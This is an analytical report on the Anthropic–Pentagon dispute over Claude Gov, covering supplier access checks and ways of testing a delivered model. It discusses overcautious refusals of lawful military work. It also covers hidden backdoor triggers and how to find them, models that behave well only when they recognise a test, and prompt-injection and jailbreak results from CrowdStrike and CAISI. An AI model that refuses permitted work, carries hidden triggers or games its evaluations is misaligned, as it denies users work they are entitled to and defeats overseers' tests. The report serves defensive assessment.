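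The phase-out is also awkward for the government, because Hegseth claimed an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once under Section 4713, as The National Law Review reported, yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic complained to the D.C. Circuit that it had to keep supplying the department for up to six months while other contractors could not use its products. The delay has an innocent explanation, since removing software from military systems overnight can itself be dangerous. An assessor would want to know what precautions the department took in the meantime. The audit Michael mentioned is one, and it counts in favour of his sincerity.

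On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. When Lin asked in July whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, Harlow objected that the answer was confidential and concerned events after the decision. The government never submitted evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

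Some of this later cooperation took place under a court order. According to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, Lin's injunction of 26 March led the administration to remove its labels from Anthropic and let employees and contractors keep using Claude. Continued use after that date is therefore weaker evidence of what officials believed. But the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use any Anthropic product, and it left the Section 4713 designation in force. The email and the threat in February came before the injunction, so it can't explain them.

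Together, the officials' actions make it doubtful that they believed their own warning. They don't show whether Claude is safe, because an insincere warning can still be true. Doubts about sincerity do reduce the weight of the department's judgment, since the main reason to defer to officials on such a question is that they have studied it and mean what they say. An assessor who loses confidence in that judgment has to rely on the technical evidence, which doesn't depend on what Michael believed.

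### Sworn declarations

Most of what the California court accepted about Claude's technical workings came from two Anthropic executives, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. Both have an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government did not rebut their account of Anthropic's access to deployed models, although the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and were well placed to contradict it. That gives the account more weight than a press release would have. The government's lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the department's testing for their own argument. Still, Judge Lin ruled on written evidence, without a trial, and the lack of a rebuttal doesn't confirm the account the way an inspection would. An engineer should treat the executives' declarations as a list of statements to check on the system.

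Statements that hurt the person making them usually deserve more trust. Kaplan had no reason to exaggerate when he explained that Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit's majority quoted him in describing how the company restricts its model.

Michael's two declarations need the same caution. He wrote them after Anthropic had sued, to explain a decision he had supported, and his account of the danger changed between the two. They are most useful where they give specific details, such as the date of a meeting, because other people who were there can confirm or deny them.

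### Evidence the public cannot see

Harlow withheld the details of the executive's question because they concerned active operations. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public and most of Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't justify leaving them unchecked. A judge can read secret papers in private, and Mongan suggested a private session when the government balked at saying how it was now using Claude. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US department, can assign investigators with the right clearances.

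Lawyers with clearances can also test secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. American lawyers did this for detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and British courts appoint "special advocates", who generally cannot discuss the secret material with the person they represent after reading it. Anthropic is in a better position than most if its Top Secret facility clearance is still in force, because some of its employees should then be able to read at least part of the evidence.

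A cleared reviewer should ask who supplied each piece of intelligence, whether that person had first-hand knowledge, and whether the intelligence predates the decision. The reviewer should also ask whether officials left out contrary evidence, and whether the intelligence describes a means of sabotage or only somebody's opinion of the company. A message in which an Anthropic manager discussed hiding a trigger in Claude would greatly strengthen the government's case, while a report that some employees disliked a military operation would add little. The reviewer can then publish which of the separate claims the secret material supports, and how strongly, without revealing the source.

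Lin drew on earlier D.C. Circuit rulings that require the government to hand over its unclassified evidence before it labels an organisation a security risk, unless it can show real urgency. The California record contained no secret evidence, because the government filed all of it on the public docket. The Pentagon may have intelligence that it chose not to submit. Until someone with a clearance has read that intelligence, an assessor can only mark any part of the allegation that rests on it as untested.

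## Checking whether the supplier can reach a deployed system

The same weights can run in different places, so an engineer checking whether Anthropic can reach a running copy of Claude first has to find out whose computers it runs on.

### Three ways to run the same model

Many customers use a commercial AI model that runs on the supplier's servers. Their software sends each prompt over a network, and the servers send back an answer. The supplier can stop this at any time by closing the customer's account. It can also replace the model or change the standing instructions that go with every prompt, and the customer might notice only that the answers had changed. The servers normally need prompts in readable form to answer them, so the supplier could store or look at them. It can promise not to, but the customer can't check this from outside.

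A supplier can instead give its model's weights to a cloud company, which runs them in a government region, a set of data centres reserved for government work. The cloud company can then stop the model or install a different one, and some of its administrators may be able to read prompts. The supplier may have no further role, or it may keep a support account, receive usage logs or operate a filter on the prompts. All of these arrangements are called government cloud, so an assessor can learn little about the supplier's access from the name.

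The cloud company may also own part of the supplier. In its April brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic named Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell cloud computing, as owners of 10 percent or more of its stock. Either would risk a lot of government business by helping with sabotage, but an assessor who relies on a cloud company to report a supplier's misconduct should know about such a shareholding.

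The military can also run a model on machines with no link to any outside network, so somebody has to carry each new file in by hand. The supplier can't send these machines a command or receive anything from them, though it could still affect them through a person with access or through hidden behaviour already in the weights. Isolation slows upgrades and repairs, and the supplier can't look at a fault to fix it.

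| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can read its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's servers | The supplier, at any time | The supplier, perhaps without the customer noticing | The supplier, whatever it has promised |
| A cloud partner's government region | The partner; the supplier only if it has an account or the system depends on its servers | The partner or the customer; the supplier only if one of them gives it a route | The customer and some of the partner's staff; the supplier only if logs or prompts reach it |
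| Isolated government machines | The government staff and contractors who run them | The same people, by carrying in new files | The same people |

The table covers stopping a model against the customer's wishes. A customer can always stop using a model, and an intermediary can stop it for many customers at once. After Trump's order in February 2026, the General Services Administration told other agencies that its AI platform, USAi, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep staff from using Anthropic's tools. Agencies that relied on USAi lost access to Claude because the General Services Administration suspended it, so an assessor who looks only at the supplier will miss others who can switch a model off.

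### A remote-access test on two buses

A Norwegian test of electric buses is a good example of how to isolate a product and observe it. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether their makers could interfere with them remotely. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* gives Ruter's results for a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL.

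Fortune (2025) reported that the testers took the buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. This makes it much easier to tell which signals come from the bus itself. Newsday carried a photograph of a test of the Yutong bus's communication system in August 2025, and Ruter published its results that autumn.

Ruter found that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send out pictures. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Chinese bus could, and its maker, Yutong, had direct digital access to each vehicle for updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

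Newsday went further, writing that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter had found a route to the power controls but did not report that anyone had used it to stop a bus. An assessor should record those as separate findings, because a supplier might have a connection to a component and still lack a command that shuts it down. To find out, the assessor would have to try the command on a test vehicle.

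Yutong answered that remote control was technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reported that, according to the company, it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and these affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not the control of the vehicle. This is hard to reconcile with the access that Ruter found, unless Yutong meant what it does rather than what it could do. Yutong could install an update without approval if the requirement is only a rule it follows, but not if the bus rejects every unapproved update. Testers can check which is true by sending an unapproved update to a bus.

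During the investigation, experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform whose customers include Yutong. The platform's provider has since addressed them. Whatever a supplier's intentions, anyone who breaks into its systems could use the same route it keeps for legitimate maintenance. An assessor who finds such a route therefore has good reason to close it without deciding whether the supplier is trustworthy.

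Ruter could protect the Yutong bus fairly easily, because all outside communication went through one link. It began setting up a delay on incoming signals so that staff could examine updates before they reached the bus. The military can hold back a new AI model in the same way, although examining one is much harder. Ruter also warned that buses would become harder to secure as their systems became more integrated and took over more of the driving. Similarly, every extra program or database that an AI model can use is another connection to check.

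### Checking an AI system step by step

An inspection of a deployed model can follow the same approach. No step is enough by itself, and an inspector should write down what each one could have missed.

1. Map every connection and account. The inspector lists all network links, including those used for maintenance and for the software around the model, and every account that can log in, with the name and employer of the person behind it. Scans of the network and login records will often reveal things that are absent from the official diagram. The map can still miss a modem that is switched off on the day, or a contractor's shared account that several people use under one name.

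2. Look for licence checks and remote support. Some software regularly contacts its supplier to confirm that the customer has paid, and stops working if it gets no answer. Remote support tools allow somebody elsewhere to see or control a machine. The inspector reads the settings, the list of installed programs, the support contract and, where possible, the source code of the software that runs the model. A licence check that happens once a year is easy to miss. So is a support tool that a contractor installs only when something breaks.

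3. Record outgoing traffic. The inspector captures everything that leaves the system over several weeks of normal work and accounts for each destination. Parts of prompts can leave in error reports or usage statistics without anyone intending it. Encryption may hide the contents of a message, though the inspector can still see where it goes and how big it is. This step can miss rare messages, and also data that goes to an approved destination, such as a cloud company's logging service, and travels on from there to the supplier.

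4. Cut the outside link and see whether the system still works. It is best to do this on a copy, so that no real operation depends on the result, and to leave the link off for longer than any temporary licence lasts. Moving the copy's clock forward can reveal an expiry date. A failure may have an innocent cause, such as a login service that runs elsewhere. If the system keeps working, the supplier can't disable it by withholding a reply. That doesn't rule out a stop command sent while the link is on, which is why the inspector also needs the map of connections.

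5. Confirm that nobody can replace a file without the customer's approval. The inspector calculates a hash of each file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file, and compares it later with a fresh calculation. This should cover the weights and also the filters, standing instructions and programs around them. The inspector then tries to install a changed file from each account on the map. If the system accepts any file with the supplier's digital signature, the supplier can replace the model without asking. Matching hashes only show that the files are the ones the customer approved, and those may have been harmful from the start. An administrator with enough access could also tamper with the checking program.

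6. Repeat the checks after each change. A new model, a software patch, a repair or a new maintenance contractor can open a route that did not exist before. Automatic comparison of files and accounts helps between inspections. The weak point is a change that nobody reports, for example when a technician connects a laptop for an hour to fix a fault.

Contractors are the hardest part of this check. Inspectors may confirm that none of the supplier's employees can log in, even though a contractor who works closely with the supplier has full control of the system. The supplier could ask that contractor to install a file or pass on prompts, and the login records would look normal. Sorting accounts by employer reveals this risk. The military can reduce it by requiring two people from different organisations to approve any change to the model, and by having its own staff read the logs.

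If the military or its contractors run the machines, most of these steps need no help from the supplier. The main exception is getting the source code of any software the supplier provided with the weights. A government that alleges remote access to such a system is therefore better placed to prove it than the supplier is to disprove it.

### Claude Gov after delivery

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deploying Claude Gov is to provide the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The model therefore runs in a partner's cloud or on government machines, not on Anthropic's servers. Ramasamy also declared that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts.

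An inspector could test each of these statements. Comparing hashes taken weeks apart would show whether the model's files had changed. The map of accounts would show whether anyone from Anthropic can log in, and recorded traffic would help show whether prompts leave the network. To check that Anthropic can't shut the model down, the inspector would have to cut the outside link and look for any route that could carry a stop command.

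Claude Gov's monitor deserves a separate check because it handles every prompt it scores. According to Ramasamy, it only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In its brief, Anthropic claimed more broadly that it can't operate or access any classifiers, probes or other monitoring tools that run alongside the deployed model. (A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless.) An inspector can check where the monitor stores its scores and who can open them, then enter prompts that should score highly and see whether anything blocks the answer. The scores are sensitive even without the prompts, since a sudden run of high ones might reveal an unusual operation.

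Anthropic can change Claude only by supplying a whole new model, so each change has to pass an approval process. Ramasamy says that cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations before a new model goes into use, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluations.

In describing the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and "could in theory push updates to the software". Pushing an update usually means sending it straight to the customer's machine, but on the evidence that the California court accepted, Anthropic can only offer a new model and wait for approval.

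The description of Claude as static applies only to its weights. Somebody can change the filters and standing instructions around a model in minutes without retraining it, and a changed instruction could make the model refuse work it did the day before. On the accepted evidence, Anthropic cannot make such changes to Claude Gov once it is running, which leaves the department's own staff, the cloud provider and the prime contractor. An assessor should ask which of them maintains the filters and instructions, and whether Anthropic advises them on it.

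### How the government gave up the claim of remote access

Michael's two declarations show that the government moved away from this claim within a week. In the first, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. The second had a section on Anthropic's access to the model and control over it on the department's systems. That section was the natural place to describe a remote connection, but Michael did not claim there was one.

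By the summer, the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could affect a deployed model during an operation. Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded". She added that the bare assertions in Michael's original memorandum could not have created a real dispute about the facts, even if the government had tried to rely on them.

The question also came up in the D.C. Circuit, which told the two sides to address how Claude operates once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic denied having any access to the model in classified environments. In that court too, the government abandoned its claim about manipulation after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two courts' opposite rulings therefore don't reflect a disagreement over whether Anthropic has a kill switch.

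The concession makes Anthropic's account more credible. But lawyers sometimes drop an argument because it is hard to prove or because they have a better one, and the officials behind the court papers may never have looked at the servers. The public knows about Claude Gov's deployment from declarations and concessions, not from a published technical inspection. When Lin reviewed the designation under Section 3252, she admitted Ramasamy's declaration only as background on the technology, because the administrative record did not cover the subject, and said that her conclusion did not depend on it.

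The audit Michael mentioned may already have covered some steps in an access inspection. The government could publish the audit's method and a list of the connections and accounts it examined, with sensitive names removed. Outsiders would learn more from this than from another declaration by either side.

The evidence for "no kill switch" is also limited, because Anthropic's brief makes the claim only about existing arrangements and classified environments. Defence contractors also sell the government products that include Claude, and some use an API, which lets one program send requests to another. If one of those products sends its prompts to the commercial Claude on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could cut it off by closing the account, and the commercial model's safeguards could intervene in real time. A contractor's maintenance or logistics tool might then stop working while Claude Gov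 kept working. An assessor needs a list of every defence product that uses Claude and where the model runs in each.

The government might also change how it runs Claude. Moving from isolated machines to a connected cloud, or signing a new support contract, could give Anthropic access that it did not have in 2026. Findings about access need a date and a description of the system, because they can't be relied on for the next installation.

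### The arrangement OpenAI described

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, rival AI developer OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the supplier stays much more involved. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates a "safety stack" of protective layers around them and says it has full discretion over it. It runs and updates classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government on the deployment.

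OpenAI presented this involvement as an advantage. It prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, and it wrote that the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody violates these prohibitions. To do that, it would need some view of how the Pentagon uses the models, even if it saw only the classifiers' results. It also refused to put its models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones), partly because someone could use them there for autonomous killing.

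An inspector checking access to OpenAI's Pentagon system would find software that OpenAI runs, a way for OpenAI to change that software, and OpenAI staff close to the deployment. Anthropic says it has none of these with Claude Gov. OpenAI did not say whether its classifiers can block a request or only flag it, or whether the Pentagon has to approve each update. An inspector could answer the first question by entering a forbidden request on a test system, and the second by checking whether a new classifier can go live without government approval. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it did not say how quickly the models would then stop working.

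The Pentagon seems to have accepted more technical access from OpenAI than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's original warning that a supplier could interfere in the middle of an operation. The government can answer that it knowingly agreed to OpenAI's role and can plan for it, and that the contract allows use for all lawful purposes. A filter both sides agreed to isn't sabotage, but OpenAI could misuse its access too, so the Pentagon's reason for accepting that risk has to be that it trusts OpenAI more than Anthropic. Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested at the May hearing that trust was the main issue with Anthropic too. A network inspection can show how much trust in the supplier an arrangement requires, but it can't measure that trust.

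The more thoroughly the military isolates a model, the less its supplier can do about misuse. OpenAI criticised other AI companies for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. That fairly describes Anthropic's position with Claude Gov. One compromise would be to let an inspector general or another cleared reviewer read the logs and report violations, which would give the supplier some assurance without giving it access to the system.

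## Testing how a delivered model behaves

Cutting a model off from its supplier does not remove behaviour that the supplier trained into the weights before delivery. Any customer that can run the model can look for such behaviour without the supplier's help, by giving the model tasks and judging its answers. But testers learn only how the model responds to the prompts they try.

### Acceptance tests

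An acceptance test is the customer's check that a product does what it is supposed to, made before anyone relies on it. For a language model, testers run the model on a set of tasks and compare the results with a pass mark. They should set the pass mark beforehand so that they aren't tempted to accept whatever the model scores.

Test tasks have to resemble the real work. If analysts will use the model to summarise intercepted messages, a realistic task contains hundreds of messages full of misspellings, code words and gossip, with one warning among them. Old cases make good tasks because analysts already know how they turned out. Testers should also run the model with the standing instructions, filters and databases it will have in service, because any of these can change its answers.

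A score also needs a baseline. A commander told that the model misses four warnings in a hundred can't judge that figure without knowing whether human analysts miss two or ten. Testers can set a baseline by giving the same tasks to people, the previous version of the model and a competitor's model. Small differences take many runs to find. Testers need about 1,050 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5 to 8 percent, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

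Testers also need to repeat each task, because a language model picks its words partly by chance and the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If the model goes wrong on a prompt one time in ten, five runs have a 41 percent chance of showing the fault at least once, and thirty runs have a 96 percent chance.

The testers should not depend on the supplier for their tasks, scoring or income. A supplier that knows the tasks can train a model to pass them, and it may do so unintentionally if it uses the customer's complaints about one version to improve the next. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. In a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, testers should also be independent of the accuser, because an official who has called a supplier hostile has a stake in the results.

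### The Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov

Judge Lin's August order describes how the Pentagon tests a new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Testers from the department and from outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real applications, including the scenarios in which the department intends to use it. They compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic's role is to respond to the department's feedback and requests.

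The description comes from Ramasamy, the Anthropic executive, who says Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. The department could have given a fuller account but chose to rely on his. Lin's summary of his account doesn't include the number of prompts, the scores or the pass mark. It also leaves some doubt about who does the testing, because the main text mentions the cloud providers alongside the department, while a footnote mentions the department's prime contractors. A contractor that has built a product on Claude would want the model to pass, and a cloud company that owns Anthropic shares might too. The department's own results would therefore be the most useful for a cleared reviewer to read.

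The administrative record contains nothing about any of this, including why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The omission is hardest to excuse for drift, because tests that compare one version of a model with another are designed to detect it.

The government also offered no evidence against Anthropic's position that the existing tests would identify vulnerabilities Anthropic had introduced. Lin could accept that position because nobody contested it, but an engineer should be more careful. Testing with realistic prompts will probably expose a fault that occurs often but miss one that only a rare trigger activates. The government could have shown this with a short calculation, without using secret evidence.

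Ramasamy also declared that, outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. Customers can only complain about faults they notice, so this feedback is reassuring evidence of everyday reliability but almost no evidence about concealed sabotage.

### Changing one detail at a time

An ordinary acceptance test can miss a model that works well for most users and badly for a few. In paired testing, testers look for this by running the same task twice and changing only the user, the mission or the country. They might ask how much fuel a convoy of 40 lorries needs to cross 300 kilometres of desert, saying in one version that it belongs to the US Army and in the other that it belongs to a relief agency. The right answer is the same, so if the model gets the army's figure wrong more often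 over many runs, the mention of the army is affecting its answers. The changed detail must be irrelevant to the task, because different users sometimes need different answers. For example, a hospital and an artillery unit may need different advice about where to park.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. The US cybersecurity company examined R1, a model released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. Because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, CrowdStrike could run R1 itself and avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app.

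CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. A standing instruction told the model it was a code-generating assistant, and CrowdStrike added phrases about the customer, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings of this instruction, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the security of every answer from 1 to 5. To check the grader, a person marked 85 of the answers by the same scheme, and the grader was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

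Without any added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, gives 16 percent for a Western open-source model in the same test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the instruction specified code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the relative increase is 43 percent, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred.

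The rise could be due to chance. Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per wording, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 at the baseline if that also rests on 250. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 3 percent of the time. Across 120 altered wordings, even a model with no bias would be expected to produce three or four such gaps. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. The better evidence is that the significant results clustered in wordings that mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), as a political explanation predicts.

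The grader could also have caused some of the difference. Random marking errors would make a real difference harder to detect, but a grader that scored answers differently because they contained the word "Tibet" could create a false one. Testers can prevent this by removing the political words from the answers before grading.

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and claimed to have followed PayPal's best practices. Given the same request without the Tibetan customer, R1 wrote secure code. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked several times for a complete website with a Uyghur theme, and every attempt had severe flaws. In the version it describes in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page. The websites R1 wrote for a football fan club also had flaws,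 but much milder ones.

### A difference is not a motive

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike acknowledged that it lacked the information to determine the cause.

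Some coverage was less careful. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability". This suggests that DeepSeek acted deliberately, which the experiment could not show. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about new dangers. But it published its method and its list of wordings, and anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the test.

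If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, it supports a milder version of the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic. A supplier could train its principles into a model in good faith and produce one that works less well for customers or missions those principles disfavour. Neither the supplier nor the customer would know without testing for it. The California record contains no evidence that this has happened to Claude. Still, the possibility is a better reason to test the model than the suspicion that an executive will order sabotage, because it could happen without ill will.

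Testers could use Anthropic's two restrictions to decide which details of a request to change. For example, they could ask Claude Gov for the same image-recognition code for a warehouse camera, a drone that alerts its operator and a drone that fires without an operator. A refusal of the last request would be unsurprising given the company's position, but noticeably worse code for the drone with an operator would be an important finding. Testers could also name the Pentagon as the customer in some runs and an allied defence ministry in others. Only the department and its contractors can run these tests on the deployed version, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Gov's weights.

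CrowdStrike could find its effect because China's political sensitivities are public knowledge, and it said such biases are fairly easy to anticipate. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also public, so testers can easily look for an accidental bias related to it. Deliberate sabotage is harder to find, because a competent saboteur would choose a trigger unrelated to the dispute.

### Counting refusals separately

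In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in that reasoning it often planned the task in detail, sometimes with pieces of code, before replying that it could not help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the term is misleading because the refusal comes from training and nobody can operate it remotely.

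Combining refusals and wrong answers into one total hides information a commander needs. Suppose one model attempts all of 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong, while another refuses 250 and gets 50 wrong. The first has the higher success rate, 90 percent against 70 percent, but 10 percent of its answers are wrong, compared with under 7 percent of the second model's. The second is safer for an analyst who can do the refused tasks by hand, but worse for someone who has ten seconds to act.

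The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned about refusals. As MeriTalk reported, Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A person using Claude notices a refusal at once, but in an automated system the next program may receive a refusal instead of the coordinates it needs, and either stop or continue with old data. The test therefore has to cover the whole chain of programs, and it should record whether the system warns anyone.

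Some refusals are intended. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Armies also do legitimate work on closely related subjects, such as planning how to decontaminate a base after a nerve agent attack. Testers can find where the refusals begin by moving in small steps from plainly acceptable requests towards forbidden ones. They should record partial and evasive answers as well as outright refusals, and whether rewording a refused request gets an answer. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model, so they can't replace such a test of Claude Gov.

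### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government compares models systematically through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The US models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

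NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lag US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives figures from the security tests. CAISI had the models act as agents, carrying out tasks with other software, and gave them material containing malicious instructions. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the US models to follow those instructions, and the hijacked agents carried out simulated phishing, ran malware and stole data. In a test of jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model complies, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. The DeepSeek models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the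 US models.

All but the last of these findings concern outsiders attacking the model. A model that outsiders can easily hijack is dangerous in a military network, but that weakness isn't evidence that the supplier planned to exploit it. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Twelve times" could mean 60 percent against 5, or 1.2 percent against 0.1, and a buyer would respond very differently to the two.

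CAISI had an interest in the outcome of its tests. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) reported that CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI", and that its evaluation followed a call in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Giving every model the same benchmarks limits how much that interest can affect the scores, but the evaluator still chooses the benchmarks and the comparisons.

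In its jailbreaking test, CAISI treated refusals as a security feature, but five months later the Pentagon treated Claude's refusals as a risk. The two positions are compatible, because CAISI used malicious requests and the Pentagon was worried that Claude would refuse lawful military work. A good test of a defence model would include both kinds of request and report the results side by side. CAISI or a similar body could run the same military tasks on Claude Gov and its competitors to check the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models.

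### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and find no failure. If the model's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately this upper limit.

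The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that their inputs resemble the ones the model will meet in service. Running 100 prompts 30 times each also gives 3,000 trials, but the results mostly provide information about those 100 prompts. A failure rate just under 0.1 percent may still be too high, since at 10,000 prompts a day it would mean an average of almost ten failures daily.

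A backdoor violates the assumption about inputs because the saboteur chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of 3,000 trials includes it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000, or about 0.3 percent. Testers would need around three million trials for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

Testers can do much better by guessing what a saboteur would find useful. If the trigger is the name of a single town, they can run a few tasks with each of 2,000 towns in the likely theatre of operations and be sure of including it. They can also put future dates into prompts, since a model without access to a clock can get the date only from its input. A trigger that combines several conditions is harder to find, because 2,000 towns, 12 months and 50 types of weapon make 1.2 million combinations.

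Sabotage would be difficult for the vendor too, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon words its prompts. It would have to guess a trigger phrase common enough for soldiers to use in the intended operation but obscure enough for testers to miss.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone also depends on how likely sabotage seemed beforehand. Suppose the initial suspicion is 20 percent, so that 200 of 1,000 such suppliers have sabotaged their models. A test that detects 60 percent of sabotage and never raises a false alarm would expose 120 of them. The other 80 would pass along with the 800 honest suppliers, so 80 of the 880 that pass, or about 9 percent, would be saboteurs. If the initial suspicion were only 1 percent, 4 of the 10 saboteurs would pass along with 990 honest suppliers, and the suspicion would fall to about 0.4 percent.

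| Suspicion before the test | Saboteurs per 1,000 | Caught | Undetected | All that pass | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 880 | about 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 994 | about 0.4% |

Two people can therefore see the same clean test result and still disagree. An official who started at 20 percent may reasonably think that 9 percent is still too high for a weapons system. Lin, who found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, would presumably have started much lower. More tests help only if they can catch what the others missed, so repeating the same test would barely change the official's estimate. A second test that also catches 60 percent, and misses for unrelated reasons, would lower it from 9 percent to about 4.

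The 60 percent is an assumption, and nobody has a good figure for a real saboteur. Testers could get a rough estimate by having colleagues hide faults in copies of a model they can retrain, then counting how many faults they find. However, colleagues' faults may be easier to find than an enemy's.

Real tests also raise false alarms. If the same test wrongly flags 5 percent of unsabotaged models, an alarm raises a 20 percent probability of sabotage to 75 percent, but a 1 percent probability to only about 11 percent. Most alarms about a supplier that nobody had good reason to suspect would therefore be false, so the next step after an alarm is to reproduce the fault and look for its cause.

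### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it does in service. By 2026, evaluators could no longer rely on this with the most capable models, which sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Test prompts are often recognisable because they tend to be short and tidy, involve invented people, and lead neatly to a point where the model has to choose between good and bad behaviour.

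A saboteur could exploit this by training a model to do its work properly only when the prompt looks like a test, so that ordinary use would trigger the sabotage. A model could also learn by accident to behave better in apparent tests if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked artificial.

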